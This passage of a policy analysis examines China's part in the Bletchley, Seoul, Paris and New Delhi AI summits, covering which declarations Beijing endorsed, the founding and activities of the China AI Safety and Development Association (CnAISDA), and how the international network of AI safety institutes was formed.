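Zhang also met Macron on 10 February. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative and reaffirmed that France upholds "strategic autonomy", its term for making its own decisions without depending on the United States. The French president's office does not seem to have published its own account of the meeting.

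Macron's public speech that day was friendly to China but more commercial. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he said that France wanted to work with the United States, China, India "and the whole world". He announced €109 billion of investment in France and urged European companies to buy European technology, saying that customers in America, China and India also prefer a good product made at home.

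### What DeepSeek changed

The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, three weeks before the summit. In *Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to attend Paris AI summit*, Dang wrote that DeepSeek's chatbot performed about as well as ChatGPT at a fraction of the training cost, and presented Zhang's trip largely in the context of that achievement.

Xi and Macron had arranged China's presence the year before, so R1 cannot explain it. R1 might have influenced the choice of Zhang, since Beijing named him only in February. But the foreign ministry said his trip was meant to carry out the 2024 joint statement, and a meeting of leaders called for someone of roughly his rank anyway.

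R1 had more effect on how others saw the delegation, because China now had a model to rival the best-known American one. Europeans had mixed feelings about this. CEPA, a Washington think tank, described R1 as an opportunity for Europe, because it suggested that laboratories with fewer resources could compete, and as a threat, because Chinese models might leave European ones further behind. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* that Macron was promoting Europe as a "third way" that would not rely too heavily on either China or the United States.

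The model also made governments more wary. Several restricted DeepSeek's service after reports that it was storing users' data insecurely in China. In the two weeks before the summit, Italy blocked it and Australia banned it from government devices. Both then endorsed the same statement as China. In New Delhi a year later, Macron named DeepSeek and Stargate, an American data-centre project, as the announcements that had turned AI into a field of strategic competition, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*.

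### What the Paris Statement asks for

The Paris Statement is mainly about spreading AI and making it sustainable. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists six priorities: wider access, trustworthy AI, innovation without concentrated markets, good effects on work, environmental sustainability and international coordination. The endorsers also favour open models, within each country's rules, which suited France's Mistral as well as DeepSeek.

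| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Catastrophic harm, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | None named |
| Next steps on safety | Joint research and national policies | Shared thresholds for severe risk | Further work on transparency and risks to information |
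| Developing countries | Support for building AI capacity | Capacity building and joint research | A central theme, with a new platform for public-interest AI |
| AI's use of energy | Not covered | Low-power chips and cleaner data centres | An observatory with the International Energy Agency |

The most concrete item is the platform for public-interest AI, which would fund and support shared data, models, computing power and training that any country could use. The Élysée's first release of the statement lists nine founding members, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, but not China. The statement also welcomes the energy observatory and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. China could endorse all of this without paying for any of it or changing a law.

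The Paris Statement covers safety in one short paragraph. Its endorsers, including China, commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety, although China had not endorsed the Seoul ministerial statement. The Seoul ministers had hoped to develop proposals on risk thresholds before Paris, but the Paris Statement does not mention thresholds. Beijing therefore did not have to decide again whether to negotiate limits on frontier AI with foreign governments. Concordia AI thought the Paris summit had failed to produce concrete safety protocols like those of Bletchley and Seoul. The Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

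China also gained a small favour in the statement's closing paragraph, which lists the 2025 World AI Conference, China's own event, among the meetings at which governments would "follow up on our commitments". However, the statement does not name the Global AI Governance Initiative, and it acknowledges the work of the G7 and the OECD, neither of which includes China.

One sentence also changed very late. In the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February, the endorsers mapped existing areas of AI governance. In the final text they only "take notes" of discussions in other forums. The mapping appears instead in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, which Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French chairs of the working group, issued in their own names. Nobody has said publicly who wanted the change.

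### The human-rights wording

The Paris Statement's endorsers want AI to be ethical, safe and "human rights based". They also call for a "global reflection" that covers human rights law and gender equality. Adamson and Madhani called China's endorsement a "surprise move", given long-standing criticism of its human-rights record.

China's acceptance of the phrase "human rights-based" in the Paris statement was less surprising than it looked. The phrase was already in the draft of 7 February, so it was not a last-minute demand. China had also accepted a reference to protecting human rights at Bletchley, and one to fundamental rights in its joint statement with France. Chinese state media reported the phrase too, at least in English. CGTN's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* repeated it in the second paragraph.

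The Paris Statement still went a little further than the Bletchley Declaration, since it makes human rights a basis for AI rather than one item on a list. But it does not define those rights, and Beijing has long argued that economic development is the most important right for poorer countries. Critics of Chinese surveillance can now cite the statement's wording to Beijing, though they have no procedure to make it comply.

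### How many endorsed it

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission endorsed the Paris Statement, for a total of 60 endorsers. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025) and the Canadian version list the same endorsers.

Most of the confusion comes from the Élysée's first release, which had 73 numbered entries. It listed Estonia twice, left out Cambodia, and included 15 organisations, among them the OECD, Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face, so anyone counting from it had to decide which entries to include. CSIS gave a total of 61 countries and regional blocs, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64, which is also the number beside the last international body before the list turns mostly to private groups. The number of signatories could also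 have changed, because the Élysée told reporters that more countries might sign in the hours after the summit, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill. Xinhua's figure of "more than 30 countries" seems to refer to the leaders and senior delegates at the summit.

### The American and British refusals

The British government said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address national security. The United States gave no immediate reason, though CSIS reported that Washington disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*, a British minister, Alex Norris, denied that Britain had refused to sign in order to side with the United States.

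The day after Zhang's speech, the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation (Vance 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He also warned that working with authoritarian governments means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but the Grabien transcript has him citing cheap, subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, which left little doubt about which country he meant. Garver took the passage as a warning against the kind of cooperation Zhang had just offered.

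### Whether Beijing gained

Adamson and Madhani called the Trump administration the "glaring outlier" and wrote that China's endorsement had widened the gap between the United States and other countries. On this view, the refusals gave China a diplomatic victory.

The contrast with the United States and the United Kingdom helped China's image. At Seoul, China had been the only listed participant not to endorse the ministers' text. Nine months later, it endorsed the Paris statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom, which had founded the series, did not. The statement required so little that Beijing could present itself as the more cooperative power while committing to very little. If Washington had endorsed it too, few people would have remarked on China's name among the 58 endorsers.

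There is much less evidence that China gained any influence over other governments. The summit's hosts had agreed to list the World AI Conference before they knew which countries would endorse the statement. Macron's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, did attend that conference in July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with French President's Special Envoy* (2025). In December Xi and Macron issued another declaration on global governance. But the ministry's *Joint Statement Between the People’s Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025) presents that declaration as building on their earlier texts, including the 2024 statement on AI, so France and China might well have issued it even if Vance had signed in Paris.

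Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada also endorsed the statement. France, an American ally, had drafted it, and nothing in it obliged endorsers to trust Chinese technology, so endorsing it did not mean choosing China over the United States. Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA at a side event in Paris, which did not depend on who endorsed the statement. The refusals to endorse it made China look better by comparison until the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later.

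## China and the network of AI safety institutes

By the Paris summit, China had a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced at Bletchley. These institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists their main jobs as doing technical research, testing models with the developers' agreement, and writing guidance. Most had budgets of around $10 million a year, though the British institute had about £50 million. The more established institutes employed 20 to 30 people.

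### How the network chose its members

China did not take part in the leaders' session in Seoul, where ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, announced the network.

The network's membership changed before its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. Germany and Italy had agreed to the Seoul text but took part only through the EU, while Kenya, which had not been at the leaders' session, joined. This left ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU.

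A government could join without having been in the leaders' group, as Kenya did, and without having an institute. CSIS found that neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would set one up, and Australia announced its own only in November 2025. In their founding mission statement, published in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the members call themselves "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", a description that could cover part of an ordinary ministry.

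The network also had no written rules on admission. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, found no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible, or for making decisions at all. They saw the network as a gathering of separate bodies rather than an organisation. CSIS thought it worked by consensus or by letting members opt in to projects because nobody had chosen another method.

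### Why China was outside

Raimondo came closest to giving an official reason. When NPR (2024) asked her that May how well the network could work without China, she said the United States was starting with "like-minded countries", which she had described earlier in the interview as countries that believe in democracy and oppose civil rights abuses. She added that "we've got work to do with China" and that she eventually wanted as many countries as possible to take part. She could imagine a common standard to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and bioterrorism. In September, according to the Associated Press' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* (2024), she said the organisers were still working out who else might come.

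DigiChina collected other explanations that observers offered in private. Beijing may have been slow to create an institute because of bureaucratic friction, because it had never set up a body of this kind, or because officials feared the embarrassment of announcing one and then not being invited. These explanations are compatible with Raimondo's, since a government that expects to be left out has less reason to hurry. But the lack of an institute cannot fully explain China's absence from the network, because Kenya and Australia joined without one.

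There were also practical reasons for caution. Adan and colleagues pointed out that institutes may not want to give rivals their techniques for drawing out a model's hidden abilities, or details of how a model is built. Results on cyberattacks can bear on national security. Much else is fairly safe to share, such as testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and advice on setting up an institute.

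They proposed several levels of membership. Countries with established institutes would vote and have full access to shared resources, while selected Chinese experts, university centres or research organisations could join working groups as associates or observers. Something similar happened informally in San Francisco, where individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings, according to DigiChina. The membership lists the network has published since then have no associate or observer category.

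### Several candidates in China

China had institutions that tested models, including the three that Brian Tse described at Seoul, but none could represent the country as its safety institute. Several groups then competed for the role, according to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

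The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came up publicly in June 2024 at the Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference, where several Chinese panellists welcomed it. In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting that sets economic and social policy, called for a system to supervise AI safety. It did not specify which risks or mention an institute. New bodies with similar names appeared in Shanghai in July and Beijing in September, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute.

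Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing body, had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is also what CnAISDA's Chinese name means. DigiChina found a separate website from that September that used the same Chinese name but listed no people or organisations. A foreign institute looking for a Chinese partner that autumn would have had trouble working out which body to contact.

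### Who belongs to CnAISDA

CnAISDA dealt with the competition by bringing eight existing institutions together. Concordia AI sorts them into three groups.

| Type | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Tsinghua University; Peking University; the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| State-backed laboratories | Beijing Academy of AI; Shanghai AI Laboratory; Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute |
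| Government-affiliated think tanks | CAICT; the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) |

The bodies set up in Beijing and Shanghai in 2024 are not on the list, although Zeng also works at the Institute of Automation, which is listed. Singer and colleagues were most surprised by the inclusion of CCID, which had played little part in international discussions of AI. CCID belongs to the industry ministry and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association. It also provides services to the military industry, which is unlikely to reassure Western governments. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may handle administration, or may represent industrial development among members more interested in safety.

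CnAISDA's address and phone number are at Tsinghua, the centre of the group. Andrew Yao, who helped convene the Ditchley Park scientists in 2023, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He told the World AI Conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council and chaired the committee behind the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms, which call for AI always to remain under human control. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, has been CnAISDA's main public advocate, though its website did not mention her when Singer and colleagues examined it.

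Yao, Xue and Zeng had all signed international warnings about extreme risks from AI before CnAISDA existed, so they probably did not adopt this concern to appeal to a foreign audience.

### The launch in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted an official side event of the Paris summit. CnAISDA presented itself there and handed out a document with six proposals. The United Nations would be the main place for governments to consult one another, while safety institutes would discuss common risks and share good practice. Leading AI countries would help developing ones build testing platforms and other infrastructure. Governments and scientists would agree on red lines and "set early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

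The English version of the last proposal is close to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which China had not endorsed nine months earlier. The proposal also went further than the January 2025 announcements of newer institutes in France and India, neither of which mentioned that people might lose control of advanced AI.

The Chinese version of the document is weaker, however. Singer and colleagues reprint both texts, and the Chinese one calls for early warning about dangerous systems but has no word for "thresholds". This may just be a loose translation, but a call for early warning need not commit anyone to a limit that a developer could cross.

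The organisation's name also differs between English and Chinese. "Safety" comes before "Development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest this may be meant to stress safety abroad and development at home. They also think the founders, who call the group a "network" in Chinese, may have preferred "Association" in English to avoid confusion with the international network.

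### Government backing without a budget

Fu wrote that CnAISDA had been "established with government support", but at first no official publicly confirmed this. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up to the Carnegie study published in AI Frontiers, reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's powerful economic planning agency, later did so. The confirmation gives foreign governments some assurance that they are dealing with an approved body, but it does not establish which ministry CnAISDA answers to or what it could agree to on China's behalf.

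The British institute had more than 100 full-time staff in mid-2025 and tested companies' models itself. CnAISDA had no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The follow-up article found the same shortages.

CnAISDA's loose structure is not unusual, since Canada, France and India also assigned the work to groups of existing organisations. The bigger difference is that it has no testing role. Its members do test models for risks ranging from politically unwelcome answers to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues could not always establish how good the tests were. A foreign institute that wanted a joint test would presumably have to arrange it with one of the laboratories.

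Singer and colleagues conclude that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. They infer this largely from CnAISDA's design. The founders launched it abroad, described it as China's version of a safety institute, and gave it almost nothing to do at home. It imposed no new limits on Chinese developers at a time when the leadership, encouraged by DeepSeek's success, was promoting AI to revive economic growth. Because CnAISDA is a coalition, officials also didn't have to choose one institution over its rivals.

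That inference is reasonable, though no official seems to have explained the decision. The lack of a domestic role is perhaps the weakest evidence for it. Chinese regulators could already demand access to chatbots before release, and a government that cared a great deal about safety might still have preferred to rely on those regulators.

Singer and colleagues also give evidence that China's top leaders are genuinely concerned about AI risks. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official account warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor risks, give warnings and respond to emergencies. But the session took place two months after the Paris launch, so it does little to explain why the government had supported CnAISDA.

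### What CnAISDA has done since

Most of CnAISDA's known activity has taken place at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In July 2025 it hosted the session where the expanded company commitments were released. It also hosted well-attended panels with foreign experts on how countries might use technical means to verify an AI agreement and on the systemic risks AI agents could pose.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of CnAISDA, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks and used it to assess Chinese and foreign models. They ran tests with Inspect, software that the British institute had made freely available, so they could use it without any agreement between the two countries. But AI Frontiers judged that CnAISDA itself had so far taken little substantive action on global risks.

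CnAISDA returned to the conference on 18 July 2026 with a closed-door meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Yao presented his team's work on automated testing and named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as kinds of risk. Participants also discussed whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards. The institute describes CnAISDA as "representing China" in its dealings with foreign safety institutes, but its account mentions no joint project and does not identify any guest as coming from one.

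There is no public record of CnAISDA working with the network. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of AI on red-teaming, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations, but Singer and colleagues do not connect either contact with CnAISDA.

Cooperation with the United States became harder in March 2025, a month after CnAISDA's launch, when the US government added the Beijing Academy of AI to its Entity List. The listing does not forbid researchers from talking to each other, but AI Frontiers notes that the limits on what they can discuss are unclear for a technical subject like AI, which is likely to discourage conversations that might cross them.

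### Counterparts with new names

CnAISDA had modelled itself on institutes that soon changed their names. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name the same month, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the same ten members that the network had at its launch.

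The network has since concentrated on how to test models well. It met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). These topics are more technical than the red lines CnAISDA proposed in Paris, and probably easier for rivals to discuss. The guidance is public, so Chinese testers can use it without China being a member. Being outside the network matters more for material that evaluators keep private. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should generally be open but should withhold sensitive data on weapons and ways to bypass safeguards.

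The American institute has changed most. In October 2026 it took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) described the "SI" label as part of an effort to change the public conversation about AI. The institute still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, by its parent agency, NIST, its work also includes assessing "adversary" systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and securing American dominance of international standards.

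The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now regularly tests Chinese models. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. NIST has also listed countering "authoritarian influence" among CAISI's aims in the network. If the network still decides by consensus, CnAISDA could join only with CAISI's agreement.

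## China at New Delhi in 2026

In late December 2025, about seven weeks before the opening, India formally invited China to its AI Impact Summit. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, told Indian media about the invitation but did not confirm whether China would attend. This was the first time India had invited China to its annual AI event as a partner country, according to an Indian report cited in Global Times' *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025).

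### A thaw with India

Such an invitation would have been unlikely a few years earlier. Chinese and Indian soldiers fought a deadly clash on the disputed border in 2020, and India then banned dozens of Chinese apps, including TikTok, on security grounds. Relations began to improve in August 2025, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Xi Jinping in Tianjin at the summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security and economic group. Direct flights and tourist visas have since resumed.

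The first public indication that China would attend came less than two weeks before the summit. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said that the Indian embassy in Beijing had been in touch to arrange visas, according to Lokmat Times' *China likely to send delegation to India’s AI Summit amid improving ties* (2026). His Washington firm regularly talks to Chinese policymakers about AI. Neither the embassy nor China's science ministry had announced anything. India's consul general in Shanghai, Pratik Mathur, later cited China's attendance as a sign of "growing positive momentum" between the two countries, according to NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy*.

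India, the summit's host, wanted better relations with China but was building its closest AI partnerships with the United States. Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body* reported that in August 2025 Indian officials were open to welcoming the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body China was setting up in Shanghai, but would not commit to joining it. India has, however, joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains that includes Japan, Britain and Australia (Fortune, 2026). During the summit India also signed an AI declaration with the United States that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation" (Free Malaysia Today, 2026).

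### Chen's delegation and speech

Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation. Wu Zhaohui held the same rank in the same ministry when he went to Bletchley. Before the summit, NDTV also listed people from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the industry ministry's think tank CCID, both founding members of CnAISDA, as expected guests, but the list does not confirm who travelled.

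Chen addressed the plenary session on 19 February. According to the science ministry's short account, republished in English by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, or I-AIIG (2026), he presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and described China's achievements in AI. He said that AI brought opportunities to all countries, along with risks that they had to face together. He promised support for AI in the Global South and committed China to carrying out a UN resolution on capacity building that it had proposed in 2024.

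According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Chen also talked about the benefits of open-source AI and drew attention to the World AI Conference that Shanghai would host that summer. IAPS noted that he did not mention WAICO, although China had announced the organisation at the previous year's conference.

Chen may have left WAICO out as a courtesy to India, which had held back from joining, since recruiting members for a Chinese organisation at a summit there would have been awkward. The founding agreement was also not ready to sign until July.

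Chen's speech seems to have been milder than Wu's at Bletchley, which alluded to the American chip controls. Neither summary of Chen's speech contains anything similar, although the American delegation announced for New Delhi included Jeffrey Kessler, the commerce official directly in charge of those controls.

### The working groups

The EU's member states received a nearly final text of the summit declaration nine days before Chen spoke. Chinese officials who wanted to influence the text had to do so earlier, in seven working groups that each covered one of the summit's themes.

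Liang Zheng, vice dean of I-AIIG, was the Chinese expert in the group on resilience, innovation and efficiency. According to I-AIIG, he took part in several rounds of consultations and made detailed recommendations on the group's results and the summit's final documents. Less is publicly known about China's preparations for Paris, and its contribution there is largely unknown.

The institute does not describe what Liang recommended, so outsiders cannot trace any sentence of the declaration to him. The passage on his group's theme suits both China and India. In it, the endorsers stress energy-efficient AI and recognise that affordable systems may widen access and speed up local innovation. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have made low cost their main selling point, and India, which is short of computing power, had just as much reason to want those lines.

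Other governments had a larger formal role. Singapore co-chaired the science group with India and Canada, according to *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a factsheet from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. The group's main product, a network of institutions that use AI in research, appears by name in the final declaration. Liang took part as an academic expert.

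His colleague Wang Jingyu travelled with the delegation and attended the working group's meetings. Wang also went to an official side event on the science of frontier AI safety, hosted by AI Safety Connect and the Brookings Institution, and met experts from the University of Oxford. China therefore had at least one researcher in the summit's discussions of frontier risks, a subject missing from the accounts of Chen's speech.

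### A smaller presence than in Paris

IAPS judged China "noticeably more muted" than a year earlier, with a smaller delegation, fewer speeches and fewer announcements. The consultancy DGA Group's report *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) also contrasts a "limited Chinese presence" with the more visible delegations of the United States and its allies, though neither source gives a headcount.

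Zhang Guoqing had gone to Paris as a vice premier and Xi's special representative, several steps above Chen in rank. More than 20 heads of state attended the New Delhi summit, so India would presumably have welcomed someone more senior than Chen. Chinese institutions had also launched CnAISDA in Paris, but they had nothing comparable to present in New Delhi.

Zhang's rank in Paris was the exception, however, as China had also sent a vice-minister to Bletchley. Even in Paris, the government delegation was "quite low-key", according to Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events, and CnAISDA attracted much of the attention. The United States also sent a less senior leader to New Delhi, replacing its vice president with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, although three under-secretaries were due to accompany him.

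People have offered several reasons for China's low profile. The simplest is that Chinese New Year, the country's biggest holiday, fell on 17 February, the second day of the summit. IAPS suggests that this may have reduced Chinese attendance. It probably did, but it does not explain why Chen, who did attend, had so little new to announce.

IAPS also mentions reports from before the summit that China intended to observe and learn without dominating the conversation. The speech fits that description, but the reported intention doesn't explain why China would choose to observe in New Delhi after sending a vice premier to Paris. Liang's suggestions also seem too detailed for a country that had come only to observe.

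A third possibility is rivalry. India presented itself at the summit as a voice for developing countries, a role China also claims, and Beijing may not have wanted to lend it prestige. But the Chinese commentators Sana Hashmi surveyed in ThePrint's *How China sees Delhi AI Summit* (2026) did not regard India as a peer competitor in AI. According to NDTV, the Chinese side had also told India that it fully supported its efforts on behalf of the Global South. Deng's *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (2026) reports that China proposed cooperation on open-source AI in September 2026 at another New Delhi summit, that of the BRICS group of emerging economies. Beijing was evidently willing to promote its AI diplomacy in India, at least in a group where it is a full member and not a guest.

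China may have been saving its news for Shanghai. Five months after New Delhi, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO, just before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. If China was already preparing that announcement, it had little reason to make a smaller one at another country's summit. Chen also used his speech to advertise the conference.

The holiday best explains the size of the delegation, and the plans for Shanghai best explain the lack of announcements. Chen's rank may simply reflect the timing of the invitation, which India sent seven weeks before the summit, while it and China were still repairing their relations. By contrast, Xi had agreed to the Paris summit nine months ahead.

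### What the declaration contains

The New Delhi Declaration has seven themes, which India called chakras, or pillars. Under each one, the endorsers make a general point and then acknowledge one or two voluntary projects.

| Pillar | What the endorsers favour | Voluntary projects |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access to what countries need to develop and use AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
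| Economic growth and social good | Wide use of AI, including open-source applications | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, industry-led measures and suitable policies | Trusted AI Commons, with shared tools and benchmarks |
| Science | Fewer barriers to research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Better access to knowledge, services and opportunities | A platform for exchanging good practice |
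| Human capital | Training, education and retraining | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Energy-efficient and affordable AI | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

The first pillar comes closest to what Chinese officials had been asking for since Bletchley. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the endorsers recognise that access to AI resources is critical to "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". A Chinese diplomat could quote that line and the sentence on removing "structural barriers" to research infrastructure against the chip controls. But the endorsers only recognise that access is important, and the United States endorsed the same words without changing its export rules.

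The participants also agreed to build a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". China's Global AI Governance Initiative contains a similar principle, that countries should respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI products. But nearly every major government in New Delhi favoured sovereignty and meant something different by it, so the phrase was not a Chinese victory. IAPS found that India meant building its own technology and that France meant independence from a few powerful companies. For the United States, it meant that other countries would buy American chips and models and run them under local control.

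The declaration does not mention frontier AI or its risks, which were the subject of the Bletchley summit, and does not use the word "safety". Yet the heads of the leading AI companies told the New Delhi summit that far more powerful systems were close. Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away and proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The declaration does not propose such a body. As in Paris, China could endorse the text without deciding whether to negotiate limits on advanced models.

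In other respects, the declaration gave Beijing less than the Paris Statement had. It does not name the World AI Conference or any other future meeting as a place to follow up on its aims, and it does not mention the United Nations, although Chen had built part of his speech around a UN resolution. But it also does not mention human rights, so China did not have to accept another reference to them.

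### What changed in the drafting

The final declaration matches the EU's draft of 10 February almost word for word, so the substantive bargaining had ended by then. The Council of the European Union had labelled that draft "revised", so at least one version came before it. A Council note of 13 February put the same text forward for the EU's endorsement.

Some traces of that bargaining remain. In December 2025 the relevant working group was called "Safe & Trusted AI", the name used in CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), an announcement of an event at an Indian university. By 10 February the heading was "Secure and Trusted AI". DGA Group reports that negotiators also renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" and left out the word "inclusivity". The Paris Statement, in the version kept by the Council of the EU, had called for "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues", while the New Delhi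 endorsers call for "multistakeholder engagement" without the word "inclusive".

DGA Group does not report who asked for these changes. Given Washington's objections in Paris, the changes look more like concessions to the United States than to China. The change from "safe" to "secure" would have meant little to Beijing, since the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.

The Trusted AI Commons also changed more in name than in substance. According to *India AI Summit*, an analysis by the Indian think tank CPPR, it is still meant to be an open store of safety resources, including evaluation tools, benchmarks and red-teaming frameworks. Chinese testers could use it, just as they already use the British institute's free software.

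### How many endorsed it

India had planned to release the declaration on Friday 20 February, but delayed it by a day to gain more signatories. Press reports then gave several different counts of signatories, each of which was correct at some point.

On 21 February the total was 88, comprising 86 countries and two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Bangladesh joined next, which explains why the Embassy of India in Belgrade's web page *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 and DGA Group's report gives the same figure. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91, which IANS reported on 24 February and the Indian government's magazine used in March. The foreign ministry's list now also includes Colombia, bringing the total to 92, of which 90 are countries.

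China and the United States were both among the endorsers from the first day. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, told AFP that such wide support, especially Washington's, was a sign that the text suited AI companies and would not meaningfully protect the public. Russia and Ukraine are both on the list, as are Iran and Israel.

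## Why China endorses some declarations and not others

China has endorsed three of the four summit declarations open to it, and no official has explained why it did not endorse the fourth, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Any explanation has to be inferred from the texts and the circumstances in which governments agreed to them. Seven explanations are plausible enough to test. Each consists of a claim about Beijing's motives and a prediction about which texts China will endorse.

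1. Content: China avoids specific duties on severe risks. It should decline a text in which governments plan shared risk thresholds and accept texts without them.
2. Human rights: China should decline texts that contain human-rights language.
3. Standing: China resents being left out, so it should decline texts that other governments shaped in sessions it could not join.
4. The host: China should endorse when it is on good terms with the host government and hold back when it is not.
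5. The United States: China takes the opposite side from Washington, so it should endorse what the Americans reject and decline what they support.
6. Solidarity: China sides with developing countries, so it should endorse whatever most of them endorse.
7. Low cost: China should endorse anything vague and widely supported, because doing so costs it nothing.

Two United Nations General Assembly resolutions from 2024 add to the small sample of four summit texts. The United States introduced the March resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and China co-sponsored it. China introduced the July resolution, on capacity building, with the United States among its co-sponsors. The March resolution is the better test, since governments rarely oppose their own drafts. In the table, "right" means the explanation correctly predicts what China did. For the UN resolutions, the country that introduced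 the text counts as the host.

| Explanation | Bletchley: endorsed | Seoul: not endorsed | Paris: endorsed | New Delhi: endorsed | UN, March 2024: co-sponsored | UN, July 2024: introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Human rights | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | No test |
| Standing | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
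| The host | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | No test |
| The United States | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Solidarity | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Low cost | Right | Unclear | Right | Right | Right | Right |

### Where the predictions fail

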